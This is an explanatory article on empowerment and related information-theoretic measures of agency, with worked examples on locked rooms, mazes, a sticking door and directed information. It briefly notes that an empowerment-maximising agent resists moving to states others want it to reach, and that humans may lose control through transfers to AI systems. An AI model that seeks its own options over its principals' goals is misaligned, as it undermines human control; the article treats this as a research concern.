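# Empowerment and other information-theoretic measures of agency

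## What it means to measure agency

In its plainest sense, agency is the capacity to act and affect the world. People often compare amounts of it, judging that a prisoner has less than a free woman, or a toddler less than an adult. Information-theoretic measures of agency are attempts to quantify these comparisons using mathematics that engineers developed for telephone lines. The best known is empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses, measured in bits.

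Suppose Ann and Beth are in separate locked rooms, and only Beth has a key. One way to start measuring how much more agency Beth has is to count the places where each of them could be in five minutes. Ann could only be in her room, while Beth could be inside or outside hers, so the counts are 1 and 2. Ann has no agency as far as leaving goes, so it would be odd to say that Beth has twice as much. Taking the base-2 logarithm of each count avoids this problem, giving log₂ 1 = 0 for Ann and log₂ 2 = 1 for Beth. The key therefore gives Beth 1 bit of agency, where a bit is one doubling of the number of possible outcomes.

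That answer depends on what counts as a place. If the four corners of each room count as different places, Ann has four outcomes (2 bits) and Beth has five (about 2.32 bits), so the same key adds only about a third of a bit. A traveller with 1,024 places to go who gains one more gets about 0.0014 bits from it. That may be right, since a first door plausibly matters more to a person than her 1,025th. But the logarithm would give the same 0.0014 bits even if the new place were the only one she had ever wanted to visit.

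### Four things people call agency

Agency is hard to measure partly because the word covers at least four things: having options, influencing the world, pursuing goals, and being the source of one's own choices. These usually occur together, so it takes slightly strange examples to distinguish them.

Beth's key gives her an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* discusses another locked-room example, from John Locke. A man wakes up locked in a room with somebody he has longed to see, and he gladly stays. Locke says the man stays voluntarily but is not free, because he could not leave if he willed to. Freedom in this sense is the power both to do a thing if one wills it and to refrain if one wills that. We can check whether the man has this power without knowing what he wants.

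Options contribute little to agency if nothing depends on them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, imagine an agent that has a hundred different actions but can perceive only one result, and so has no control over the world. A system can also have influence without options. A boulder that flattens a hut makes a large difference to the hut, and it has agency in the very broad sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* mentions first, in which agency is virtually everywhere. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) excludes such cases by requiring at least two feasible courses of action that lead to measurably different futures. A system with only one available action then scores 0 bits, regardless of its effects. Empowerment also combines options and influence, because an option adds to the score only if it shows up in what happens.

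Philosophers usually mean something more demanding by agency. In the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which is closely tied to acting for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. One flick of the switch did both, but only turning on the light was intentional. Counting outcomes does not capture this distinction, since both are effects of the switch. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde reviewed eight definitions from robotics, AI and biology and concluded that agency requires goals, or at least norms of some kind. On their account, an agent must also distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual and be an active source of what happens there. They think even very simple proto-cells meet these requirements.

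Being the source of one's choices is the hardest of the four to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free will retells a thought experiment in the style of Harry Frankfurt. A surgeon named Black secretly puts a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any inclination to vote for Bush, the device will make him decide for Clinton. Jones decides for Clinton unaided, and the device does nothing. His vote could only go one way, so a count of outcomes gives him 0 bits, yet he seems to have made the choice himself. Philosophers still argue over the case. Critics ask whether Jones's earlier inclinations settle his decision in advance. If they do, an opponent who thinks determinism rules out free will has no reason to hold him responsible. If they don't, he could still have decided for Bush.

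The same entry describes Luke, an agoraphobic whose fear stops him from even choosing to go outside. His case is roughly the reverse of Jones's, since nothing bars his way and he would go out if he chose to. Anyone who measures agency by counting unlocked doors will give Luke the same score as a neighbour without this fear. Barandiaran and colleagues face a related problem in biology. They consider whether statistics could identify the source of an activity by testing whether changes inside a system reliably precede changes around it. They are doubtful, partly because such methods typically assume stable statistics and only weak non-linearity.

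### Actions, observations and states

Measuring agency requires a model of who is acting on what. The usual model is a loop between an agent and its environment. At each time step, the agent observes something and chooses an action, and the environment changes, which affects what the agent observes next. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) represents this loop with four variables: the agent's sensor, its actuator (whatever it acts with), its memory, and the state of the world.

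The state is a full description of the environment at one moment. For Beth, it includes where she stands, where the key is and whether the door is locked. She may observe much less than that. Her policy is the rule she uses to choose actions based on what she has observed, and it may involve chance. The environment's side of the loop is a table p(s′ | s, a), which lists the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and the action a.

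The horizon is the number of time steps over which we count actions and their results. Suppose Beth needs one step to turn the key and another to walk through the door. If only her location counts, she scores 0 bits over a horizon of one step, like Ann, because she ends up inside whatever she does. Over two steps she scores 1 bit, because she can end up either inside or outside.

A mistake in the model can lead to a positive measurement of agency where there is none. Suppose a timer opens and shuts the window in Ann's room. A modeller who lists the timer's setting among Ann's actions will find that "her" actions control the window perfectly, and will credit her with 1 bit. Tsiokos deliberately tested this kind of mistake in a small simulated world, and got 1 bit under the wrong model and 0 under the right one.

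If Beth's key is in a coat pocket she has never looked in, her situation allows her to leave, but she believes she can't. *Active Inference* (2026) uses the term "true empowerment" only for what an agent can actually do, as opposed to what its environment permits or what it believes possible. However, it gives no working definition of that quantity, and its calculations use the computable versions.

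### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Counting outcomes works only when every action has one certain result, but real actions can fail, as when a key jams. Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory deals with unreliable connections, and the measures of agency use three of its quantities.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about something before one finds out. For a variable X whose outcomes x have probabilities p(x), it is

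H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has two outcomes of probability ½ each, so its entropy is 1 bit. With n equally likely outcomes, the entropy is log₂ n, which matches the count for Ann's and Beth's rooms. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is more predictable, so its entropy is only 0.47 bits. The entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p is usually written h(p), so h(0.1) = 0.47.

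Mutual information is the number of bits, on average, that knowing one variable tells you about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

This is the uncertainty about Y, minus whatever uncertainty about Y remains once you know X. Imagine a button that is supposed to control a lamp and works nine times in ten, in the following sense:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Don't press | 0.1 | 0.9 |

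If a woman tosses a fair coin to decide whether to press, the lamp is on half the time and its entropy is 1 bit. If you know what she did, you will still predict the lamp's state wrongly one time in ten, which leaves h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The mutual information between her action and the lamp is the difference, 0.53 bits. If she presses only one time in ten, the lamp is on 18% of the time, its entropy falls to 0.68 bits and the mutual information falls to 0.21 bits. If she never presses, the mutual information is zero.

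So mutual information depends on her habits as well as on the button. Channel capacity takes the habits out. A channel is a table like the one above, which gives the probability of each outcome for each input, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y).

For this button the best mixture is to press half the time, and the capacity is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits, whether or not anybody ever presses it. The capacity depends on the kind of fault. If a press fails one time in ten but the lamp never comes on by itself, the capacity is 0.76 bits, and the best mixture is to press about 46% of the time. If the lamp is on half the time whatever she does, the capacity is zero. A button that always does the opposite of its label has a capacity of one bit, since anyone who knows about the fault can allow for it.

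The button's capacity of about 0.53 bits describes repeated use. By Shannon's theorem, a very long run of presses can carry about 530 yes-or-no answers per thousand presses with hardly any errors, given a clever enough code. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that any capacity has its practical meaning in such repetition. A woman who gets to use the button once has a nine in ten chance of getting the lamp the way she wants it, rather than 0.53 of a choice.

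Capacity also differs from mutual information in that it is causal. Mutual information is symmetric, so you learn as much about the weather from a barometer needle as you learn about the needle from the weather. Klyubin and colleagues stress that capacity requires complete control over the input, which means setting X and observing Y. Pushing the needle to "stormy" does not bring rain, so the capacity from needle to weather is zero.

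Luke is a problem for the same assumption of complete control. Salge and colleagues say that the calculation treats whoever chooses the action as free, with no existing strategy to bind the choice. The capacity from "go out or stay in" to Luke's later whereabouts is therefore a full bit, even though Luke himself cannot make that choice. One could reply by removing "go out" from his available actions, which gives him a score of zero. But it takes a psychologist to determine that the action should be removed, because the formula takes the list of actions as given.

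### Why leave goals out

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately left what anybody wants out of these formulas. They were unhappy that designers of adaptive systems had to write and tweak a new utility function, a rule for which situations to prefer, for every system and task. They noticed that animals, people and game players often seek the same sort of thing whatever their specific goals: status in a group of chimpanzees, money, or mobility in Othello (the number of moves a player can make). Their advice for an agent that doesn't know what to do was "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

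Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would probably say yes, even with no bottle in sight and without comparing whole lives with and without one. Salge and colleagues suggest that people rely on a rough stand-in for future success, something like preparedness, and that empowerment quantifies it. Such a measure should be computable from what the agent can find out, and the same formula should apply to money in a bank account and to sugar around a bacterium.

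AI researchers have further reasons to measure agency. They conventionally evaluate an agent by the reward it collects, as *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes, so somebody has to specify the rewards. This is harder when an AI system assists a person, because the system often cannot observe the person's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want a measure of power partly because humans can lose control through many individually unremarkable transfers to AI systems, and nobody can track that loss without quantifying the control people still have.

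Empowerment leaves out goals, so maximising it can conflict with achieving them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not of actual reward. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its empowerment will not seek out a state that someone else wants it to reach if that state leaves it with few options.

Writers on welfare economics reached a similar idea by a different route. Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, proposed measuring the freedom of an election or a market by the entropy of the candidates' vote shares or the sellers' market shares. By this measure, the freest American presidential elections were in 1860 and 1912, when the entropy of the popular vote was 1.87 bits, and the least free was in 1964, when it was 0.98 bits. He saw some merit in the objection that a landslide after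 a serious and open campaign does not indicate a lack of freedom. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005. Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, used the mutual information between players' strategies and their outcomes, so that variety in outcomes counts only to the extent that the players' own choices produce it.

The usefulness of these measures depends on whether they track agency, in any of its four senses, and whether they can judge what one agent does to another's agency. LessWrong's *Agency Foundations* asks the second question about AI systems and human control. Rommeswinkel's example of the buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s suggests that comparing an agent's scores before and after another agent acts is not enough to answer it. The law did not oblige a black passenger to give up her seat to a white one. If she refused, the driver could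 let her sit or call the police, in which case she went to jail and lost her job. A list of her lawful moves makes her look free, and so does a list of everything she could physically do, since refusing was always possible, and Rosa Parks did refuse. Neither list shows that the driver decided whether she kept her seat or went to jail once she had refused.

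## How empowerment is defined and calculated

In its original form, empowerment involves one agent in an environment, with nobody like the Montgomery bus driver to respond to its moves. The agent takes n actions in a row, A₁, …, Aₙ, and then reads its sensor once. Call that reading O. Klyubin and colleagues defined the agent's empowerment in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from the actions to the reading:

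E = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; O).

The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the sequence, including at random. Klyubin and colleagues describe the result as the most information the agent could "inject" into its sensor by acting on the world.

In a companion paper from the same year, *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin and colleagues explain why they didn't just count actions. Two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. It is also unclear what counts as a result. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if only the page matters, but the two feel different. You can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, and a neurosurgeon might notice this, but you will never find out that you can do it. Klyubin and colleagues count only what the agent itself perceives,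 so the two hands give different results and the neuron is ignored. Many later papers use the state of the environment instead of the sensor reading, which is equivalent if the agent can observe everything.

Klyubin and colleagues also had biological reasons for wanting such a quantity. Natural selection works largely through deaths, and any population is tiny compared with the number of ways its members could behave, so they doubted that selection alone gave enough feedback to shape animals' behaviour. They conjectured that a general-purpose measure of how good a situation is could help individuals survive and speed up evolution by making the fitness landscape smoother.

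Salge and colleagues want the measure to be task-independent, local and universal. Task-independent means that it leaves out goals. Local means that an agent can compute it from the nearby effects of its own actions, without a map of the whole world. Universal means that an animal that gains a sense or loses a leg still has a value that we can compare with its old one. Homeostasis, the regulation of things like body temperature and blood sugar, is a general mechanism, but it falls short on universality because the variables differ from species to species and evolution has to find them each time.

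A drive towards empowerment could help an agent keep its options open and stay alive. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of a goalkeeper who knows nothing about the penalty taker and stands in the middle of the goal, because he can get to either side from there. A dead animal's actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero, and an agent that sought empowerment would avoid death without a separate rule against dying. Salge and colleagues reviewed eight years of work in 2013 and called the idea that animals actually behave this way a hypothesis without conclusive support. Empowerment can still be a good measure of control if that hypothesis is false.

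### Setting the action

Suppose Ann closes her curtains every evening when it gets dark, which is also when the street lamps come on. A researcher who visits at random times, half of them after dark, will find her curtains closed exactly when the lamps are on. The mutual information between the curtains and the lamps is 1 bit, but Ann has no control over the lamps, because darkness causes both.

The researcher could avoid this mistake by tossing a coin every hour, opening or closing the curtains accordingly, and then looking at the lamps, which would no longer match the curtains. In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, setting a variable this way is an intervention, which cuts the variable's links to whatever normally determines it. Salge and colleagues write a hat over the action to mark an intervention. The channel for empowerment is p(o | â), the probability of reading o when somebody sets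 the action to a, rather than p(o | a), the probability of reading o when the agent happens to choose a.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe this as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. They then imagine that a random source, unconnected to anything else in the system, picks the actions. If the sensor readings correlate with this source, the information can only have reached the sensors through the actions.

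An experimenter can do this by trying random actions and recording the results, or can instead compute the channel from a full model of the environment. Records of ordinary behaviour are sometimes enough, and Klyubin and colleagues mention the case where the whole state of the system is observable at each step, as in a simulation. For Ann, that would mean also recording whether it was dark, and comparing evenings only with other evenings. But Ann always draws her curtains in the evening, so the records contain no dark evening with the curtains open, and somebody would still have to open them to see what happens.

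### Different states and several steps

What Beth can do depends on where she is, so we usually want a value for each state s:

Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; O | s).

The channel is now p(o | a₁, …, aₙ, s), and the best distribution over actions can differ from state to state. The calculation treats each complete sequence as a single action, so an agent with two actions and three steps has eight sequences to choose from. Here the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and observes nothing until the end. Letting it react to what it observes along the way can raise the value.

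Averaging Eₙ(s) over the states gives the empowerment of an agent that always knows which state it is in. An agent that doesn't know may have much less. For example, suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end and is on when the two switches are in different positions. If Beth knows the position of the far switch, she can turn the lamp on or off, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the far switch is equally likely to be up or down and she can't tell which, the lamp has an even chance of being on whatever she does, so the channel from her switch to the lamp has a capacity of zero.

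Salge and colleagues give the general rule. Let K be whatever the agent knows about its situation, which they call the context. Then

E(no context) ≤ E(K) ≤ E(full state).

Knowledge never lowers the value, and no knowledge raises it above what full knowledge of the state would give.

*Active Inference* includes an example in which an agent raises its empowerment by gaining information. The agent is in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. It can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it is stuck there and keeps observing whatever it found. At the start, left and right look the same to the agent because each leads to cheese or shock with equal probability. It therefore has two distinguishable options, entering an arm or visiting the cue, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent enters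 an arm, its empowerment drops to 0. If it visits the cue, it can then predict a different result for each of its three actions, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

The cheese doesn't move when the agent visits the cue. Someone who already knew where it was would have calculated 1.585 bits even before the visit. So two people who disagree about an agent's empowerment may agree about everything it could physically do, and disagree only about whose knowledge to use when defining the channel.

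### Counting states in a maze

When every action has one certain result, the calculation reduces to the kind of counting we did for Ann and Beth. Mutual information is H(O) − H(O | A), where A stands for the whole sequence. If you know the sequence, you know the reading, so H(O | A) is zero and only H(O) is left to maximise. Entropy is greatest when all the possible readings are equally likely. The agent can arrange that by picking one sequence for each reading and choosing evenly among them. The result is

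Eₙ(s) = log₂ (number of different readings the agent can reach from s in n steps).

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment in a maze of 10 by 10 cells with walls between some of them. The agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. It has 5⁵ = 3,125 possible five-step sequences, but most are redundant, since stepping left and then right ends in the same place as staying still twice. On an open floor, the agent could reach only 61 cells in five steps, for an empowerment of 5.93 bits. In the maze, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46.

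In this maze, cells with high empowerment also tend to have a short average distance to all the other cells. This is slightly surprising, because the average distance depends on the whole maze and five-step empowerment only on the neighbourhood. Salge and colleagues warn that the connection can't hold in general, since the world could be completely different six steps away. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) have since proved a related result, that states with high empowerment lie at the centre of what the agent can reach. This is the centre in a geometry of probability distributions over future states, not in the physical layout.

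*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) notes that the count works for any later variable that the actions fully determine. You can count positions, sensor readings, or machine settings. Counting sensor readings never gives more than counting states, and it gives less if two reachable states produce the same reading.

### When actions can fail

Suppose Beth's door sticks. It stays shut if she waits and opens half the time if she pushes. Two outcomes are possible, but her empowerment is less than one bit because she can't open the door reliably.

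The standard way to find the capacity of such a channel is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which two information theorists published separately in 1972. It starts with some mixture of actions and improves it in rounds. In each round it gives every action a score,

d(a) = Σ p(o | a) log₂ [p(o | a) / p(o)],

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, and p(o) is the overall probability of o under the current mixture. The score is high if the results of that action stand out from what usually happens. For Beth's door, the first round goes as follows.

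1. Start with an even mixture, so that Beth pushes half the time. The door then opens a quarter of the time.
2. Score the actions. Waiting gets log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. Pushing gets ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.208 bits.
3. Average the scores, weighting each by how often Beth takes that action. This gives 0.311 bits, which is the mutual information for the current mixture.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, giving 0.667 for waiting and 0.577 for pushing. Then rescale them to add up to 1. Pushing now has a probability of 0.464.

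Then go back to the second step with the new mixture, and stop when the average hardly changes any more.

| Round | Probability of pushing | Score for waiting | Score for pushing | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

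Beth's empowerment over the door is therefore 0.322 bits, and the best mixture is to push 40% of the time. The two scores are then equal, so shifting probability from one action to the other no longer helps.

The best mixture contains less pushing than waiting because pushing makes the door's position more varied but also adds randomness that Beth doesn't control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits mutual information into two terms that capture these effects. The first, H(O), measures how varied the outcomes are. The second, H(O | A), is subtracted from it and measures how unpredictable the outcomes remain when the action is known. An even mixture gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, 40% pushing gives 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits, and always pushing gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

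Jung and colleagues suggest reading empowerment as the logarithm of an "effective" number of outcomes. For Beth's door that number is 2 to the power of 0.322, or 1.25, which is between the one outcome of a locked door and the two of a working door. They also computed empowerment for a standard test problem too large to work by hand, in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger on a grid of 25 cells. The problem has 500 states, and one move in five goes in a random direction. Over three steps, the plotted empowerment values range from 1.55 to 2.75 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or roughly 5 to 16 effective outcomes.

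Empowerment is generally low in the corners of the taxi's grid and high in the middle, as in the maze. It also rises around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger is in the car, around the destination, because the taxi can do something there that it can't do elsewhere. A designer would have marked these same places as subgoals. One could object that this match doesn't show much, since the designers of the taxi world gave the taxi hardly anything to do except move and carry passengers.

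The algorithm is dependable on small problems for two reasons. Mutual information is a concave function of the mixture, so the search can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. Each state is also a separate problem, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out, so the calculation for one state doesn't need the answers for its neighbours. It is safest to give every action some probability at the start, because the algorithm only multiplies probabilities, and an action that starts at zero stays at zero.

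Empowerment is hard to calculate over many steps because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly 9.8 million over ten. In Jung and colleagues' version, the computation needed for each round grows with the square of that number, so larger problems need approximations.

### What an agent could do and what it does

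For the sticking door, the maximisation raised the mutual information only from 0.311 to 0.322 bits. Leaving it out can greatly underestimate empowerment, although it is simpler to assume that the agent chooses evenly among its actions. Jung and colleagues give an example in which an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it chooses evenly, it ends up in the first state 99 times in 100, and the mutual information is about 0.05 nats, or less than a tenth of a bit. The capacity is 1 bit (about 0.69 nats) because the agent can choose between two states, and it reaches this capacity by taking the last action half the time.

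The same thing happens over longer horizons even when an agent has only two actions. Jung and colleagues describe a world with three states, one of which is a dead end. From the state where the two actions have entirely different results, the effective number of outcomes is 2 over one step. As the horizon grows, more and more of the action sequences finish in the dead end. If the agent chooses evenly among all the sequences, the effective number falls to 1.75 over two steps, 1.45 over three, and 1.14 over five. The capacity stays at 2 because the best mixture leaves out the redundant sequences.

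We can calculate the mutual information I_π(A; S′ | s) between an agent's actions and later states S′ for any policy π, not just an even choice among actions, and without maximising. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) calls this effective empowerment. Other papers use "actual", "actualized" or "on-policy" empowerment for closely related quantities, and some call the original, maximised quantity "potential" empowerment. Ji and colleagues note that recent work doesn't always distinguish the two. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) describes potential empowerment as a measure of how good a state is, and effective empowerment as a measure of how good a set of policies is from that state.

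Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hiker on a mountain. At the peak she could take any of several trails, so the peak has high potential empowerment, and a hiker who wanted only that would climb up and stay there. To have high effective empowerment, she has to go down different trails at different times.

The best mixture of actions is different from what an empowerment-seeking agent would do, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) stress in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. If Beth wanted as much empowerment as possible, she would work out the empowerment of each place she could get to and go to the best one. She wouldn't stand at the sticking door and push 40% of the time, because the 40% is only a step in calculating the value of standing there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise describe the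 maximising policy as a way to score the state, not a model of what the person will do.

Effective empowerment is often much easier to estimate, since it needs only records of how the agent actually behaves. For the same actions, horizon and outcomes, it can't exceed the capacity:

I_π(A; S′ | s) ≤ E(s).

An estimate from behaviour therefore gives a lower bound on what the agent could do, provided that s fully describes the state. If s omits something that affects both the action and the outcome, the bound can fail. For example, Ann's curtains and the street lamps share 1 bit of information, although her capacity to control the lamps is zero.

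The bound can also be very loose. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has an effective empowerment of zero there, however many options it has, like the woman who never pressed the lamp's button. *Active Inference* borrows an example from Daniel Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment. A footballer can send the ball to many places, but in front of an open goal he wants to score, which leaves him only one option. If he is certain to shoot, his effective empowerment is zero at the moment when his kick matters most. If he tossed a coin to decide between scoring and kicking the ball out of play, it would rise to 1 bit. If the agent in the T-maze likes cheese, it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese, so its effective empowerment is also zero throughout.

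These zeros count against effective empowerment as a measure of agency, since most people would say that the decisive striker has at least as much control as the one with the coin. Effective empowerment does reflect something about Luke, the agoraphobic, because it is zero when he never goes out, even though his capacity is one bit. But a neighbour who has no such fear, and stays in every day because she likes being at home, has the same effective empowerment and the same capacity.

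## How sensors, actions, horizon and feedback change the number

Luke and his home-loving neighbour get the same scores even though their situations are very different. One agent in one place can also get several different scores, because whoever calculates empowerment has to decide what counts as an action, what the agent senses, how many steps to count, what the agent knows at the start, and whether it can react to events along the way. Each of these choices can change the number, and some can change which of two places scores higher.

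### What the agent can sense

Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this with a box on an endless grid. The agent moves and senses its position as in their maze, and without a box its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. They then added a box that fills one cell, and calculated five-step empowerment for starting points all around it. The lowest and highest values, in bits, were:

| | Agent can't move the box | Agent can push the box |
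|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 everywhere |
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 to 7.79 |

A fixed box blocks some moves, so an agent near it can reach slightly fewer cells. A sensor for the box makes no difference here, because the box is always in the same place. If the agent can push the box but can't sense it, the empowerment map is flat, as it would be without a box. If the agent can also sense the box, the map has a peak around it.

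We can see where the peak comes from by counting the possible outcomes of two steps. Suppose the agent stands just to the left of the box. It can end up in 13 different cells, and in three of them the box could be in either of two places. For example, if the agent steps right and then left, it returns to where it started with the box one cell further away, but if it stands still, the box doesn't move. Going right and then up also leaves the box in a different place from going up and then right, and the same is true for down. That makes 16 combinations of agent and box positions, or 4 bits. An agent that can't sense the box gets log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits.

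Salge and colleagues point out that the sensor doesn't let the agent bring about any more states of the world. The agent could already push the box, and now it can tell when it has. A researcher who measures empowerment using the state of the world instead of the agent's sensor would find the peak whether or not the agent can sense the box. This matters if, for example, the box is holding a sheep pen's gate shut, because an agent that can't sense the box could still let the sheep out.

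A better sensor raises empowerment only if it picks up something the agent can affect. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, proved that one-step empowerment can't exceed either the capacity from actions to the environment or the capacity from the environment to the sensor. Empowerment can be zero even if both capacities are large. Capdepuy's example is an agent that can see but can act only by making sounds. Similarly, Klyubin and colleagues note that eyes add nothing to empowerment in a place that is always dark, unless the agent can also produce a flash of light. Then both the eyes and the flash raise its empowerment, even if the flash has no other use.

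### How far ahead to look

An agent more than five cells from the pushable box has an empowerment of 5.93 bits over five steps, because it can't move the box in that time. In general, a feature of the world affects empowerment only if the agent can reach it within the horizon.

The choice of horizon can change which of two agents has higher empowerment. Suppose one agent is in the middle of a closed room of three by three cells, and another is in a long, narrow corridor, one step from an open field. In one step, the agent in the room can reach five cells (2.32 bits) and the agent in the corridor only three (1.58 bits). In five steps, the agent in the room can reach all nine cells of the room (3.17 bits), while the agent in the corridor can reach 31 cells (4.95 bits). A one-step horizon is sensible for dodging a falling rock, but planning an escape requires a longer one.

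A very long horizon doesn't solve the problem. Salge and colleagues note that in a maze of 100 cells, an agent with 100 steps could get from any cell to any other, so every cell would score log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. In a sense this is right, because the agent can reach the same destinations wherever it starts, but a dead end then scores the same as a crossroads.

A very rich sensor has the same effect. Suppose the agent's sensor also records every action it has taken. Each of its 3,125 five-step action sequences then produces a different reading, so it scores 11.61 bits in every cell. It would get the same score even if it couldn't leave its cell, because the sensor would still record each attempted move.

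Both cases follow from a limit on empowerment. With n steps, |A| actions and |O| possible readings,

E ≤ min(n log₂ |A|, log₂ |O|).

When every state reaches this limit, the empowerment map is flat. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who know everything and can do everything see no structure in the world and have to act through mortals with limited knowledge and power. Salge and colleagues describe the choice of suitable restrictions as an open research question.

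### What the agent knows at the start

The agent's context K, or what it knows before it acts, also affects the number. Its contextual empowerment is the average

E(K) = Σ p(k) E(k),

where E(k) is the capacity when the context is k. This is the middle term of the earlier inequality, between the values for no knowledge and full knowledge.

Suppose a guard locks Beth's door at random on half of all days, and the door works perfectly on the others. If she knows each morning whether it is locked, her empowerment is 0 bits on locked days and 1 bit on the rest, an average of 0.5 bits. If she doesn't know, the door is equivalent to the sticking one, and her empowerment is 0.322 bits. A tip from a neighbour who is right three times in four raises it to 0.35 bits.

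The inequality holds on average, so learning a particular fact can still lower empowerment. When Beth learns that the door is locked, her empowerment falls from 0.322 bits to 0.

Capdepuy distinguishes two ways knowledge can help an agent. The agent can choose different actions, or it can better work out what its actions did. For Beth's door, the whole gain comes from the second. If she learned only in the evening whether the door had been locked, she could still reach 0.5 bits by pushing at random half the time, because she could then tell whether a shut door was her doing or the guard's. This is awkward for a measure of control. In the hallway with two switches, someone who learns the far switch's position only after flipping her own also gets the full 1 bit, although she could not choose whether the light ended up on or off.

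Another problem is that the context-free value depends on which states the agent is likely to be in, and so on its habits, a dependence that taking the maximum was supposed to remove. In one of Capdepuy's examples, an agent occupies one of three cells in a line and can move left, move right or stay. If it is equally likely to be at either end and doesn't know which, its one-step empowerment is 0.58 bits. But if it always moves left, it will soon be at the left end for certain, and its empowerment will be 1 bit.

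Klyubin and colleagues call the state information that gives the highest value "objective", and what the agent could learn from its own sensors "subjective". Subjective information can include at most the agent's whole history of actions and sensor readings. Which kind to use depends on the purpose. For example, a prison inspector should probably care whether Beth's door is locked, while a psychologist should probably care whether she thinks it is locked.

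### Reacting along the way

A context is what the agent knows before it starts, while feedback is what it learns as it acts. The original definition of empowerment is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes its actions in advance. In closed-loop empowerment, each action can depend on what has happened so far.

Suppose someone sets the far hallway switch at random after Beth starts walking to hers. If she has to decide in advance whether to flip her switch, her empowerment is zero, as it was when she couldn't tell the far switch's position. If she can look at the far switch on her way, she can get the light she wants, so her closed-loop empowerment should be 1 bit.

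Ordinary mutual information can understate or overstate an agent's influence here. Suppose Beth tosses a coin to decide whether she wants the lamp on, then flips her switch if needed. She always gets what she decided on, but she flips the switch half the time in either case, so the mutual information between the flip and the lamp's final state is zero. Mutual information is too high between Ann's curtains and the darkness, because Ann responds to the darkness but doesn't cause it.

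Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, deals with both problems. For actions A₁, …, A_T and states S₀, …, S_T, it is

I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to T.

At each step, directed information measures how much information the actions so far give about the new state, beyond what the earlier states give. For Beth, the earlier states include the position of the far switch. Given that position, her flip determines whether the lamp is on, so the directed information is 1 bit. For Ann, the earlier states include the darkness, and her curtains add no further information about the new state, so the directed information is zero. If the agent doesn't use feedback, directed information equals the ordinary mutual information between the actions and the whole sequence of states.

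Capdepuy brought directed information into the study of empowerment, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from that measure. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum directed information over all policies that can react to events. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that their version is never smaller than open-loop empowerment, because an agent that can react can also choose not to.

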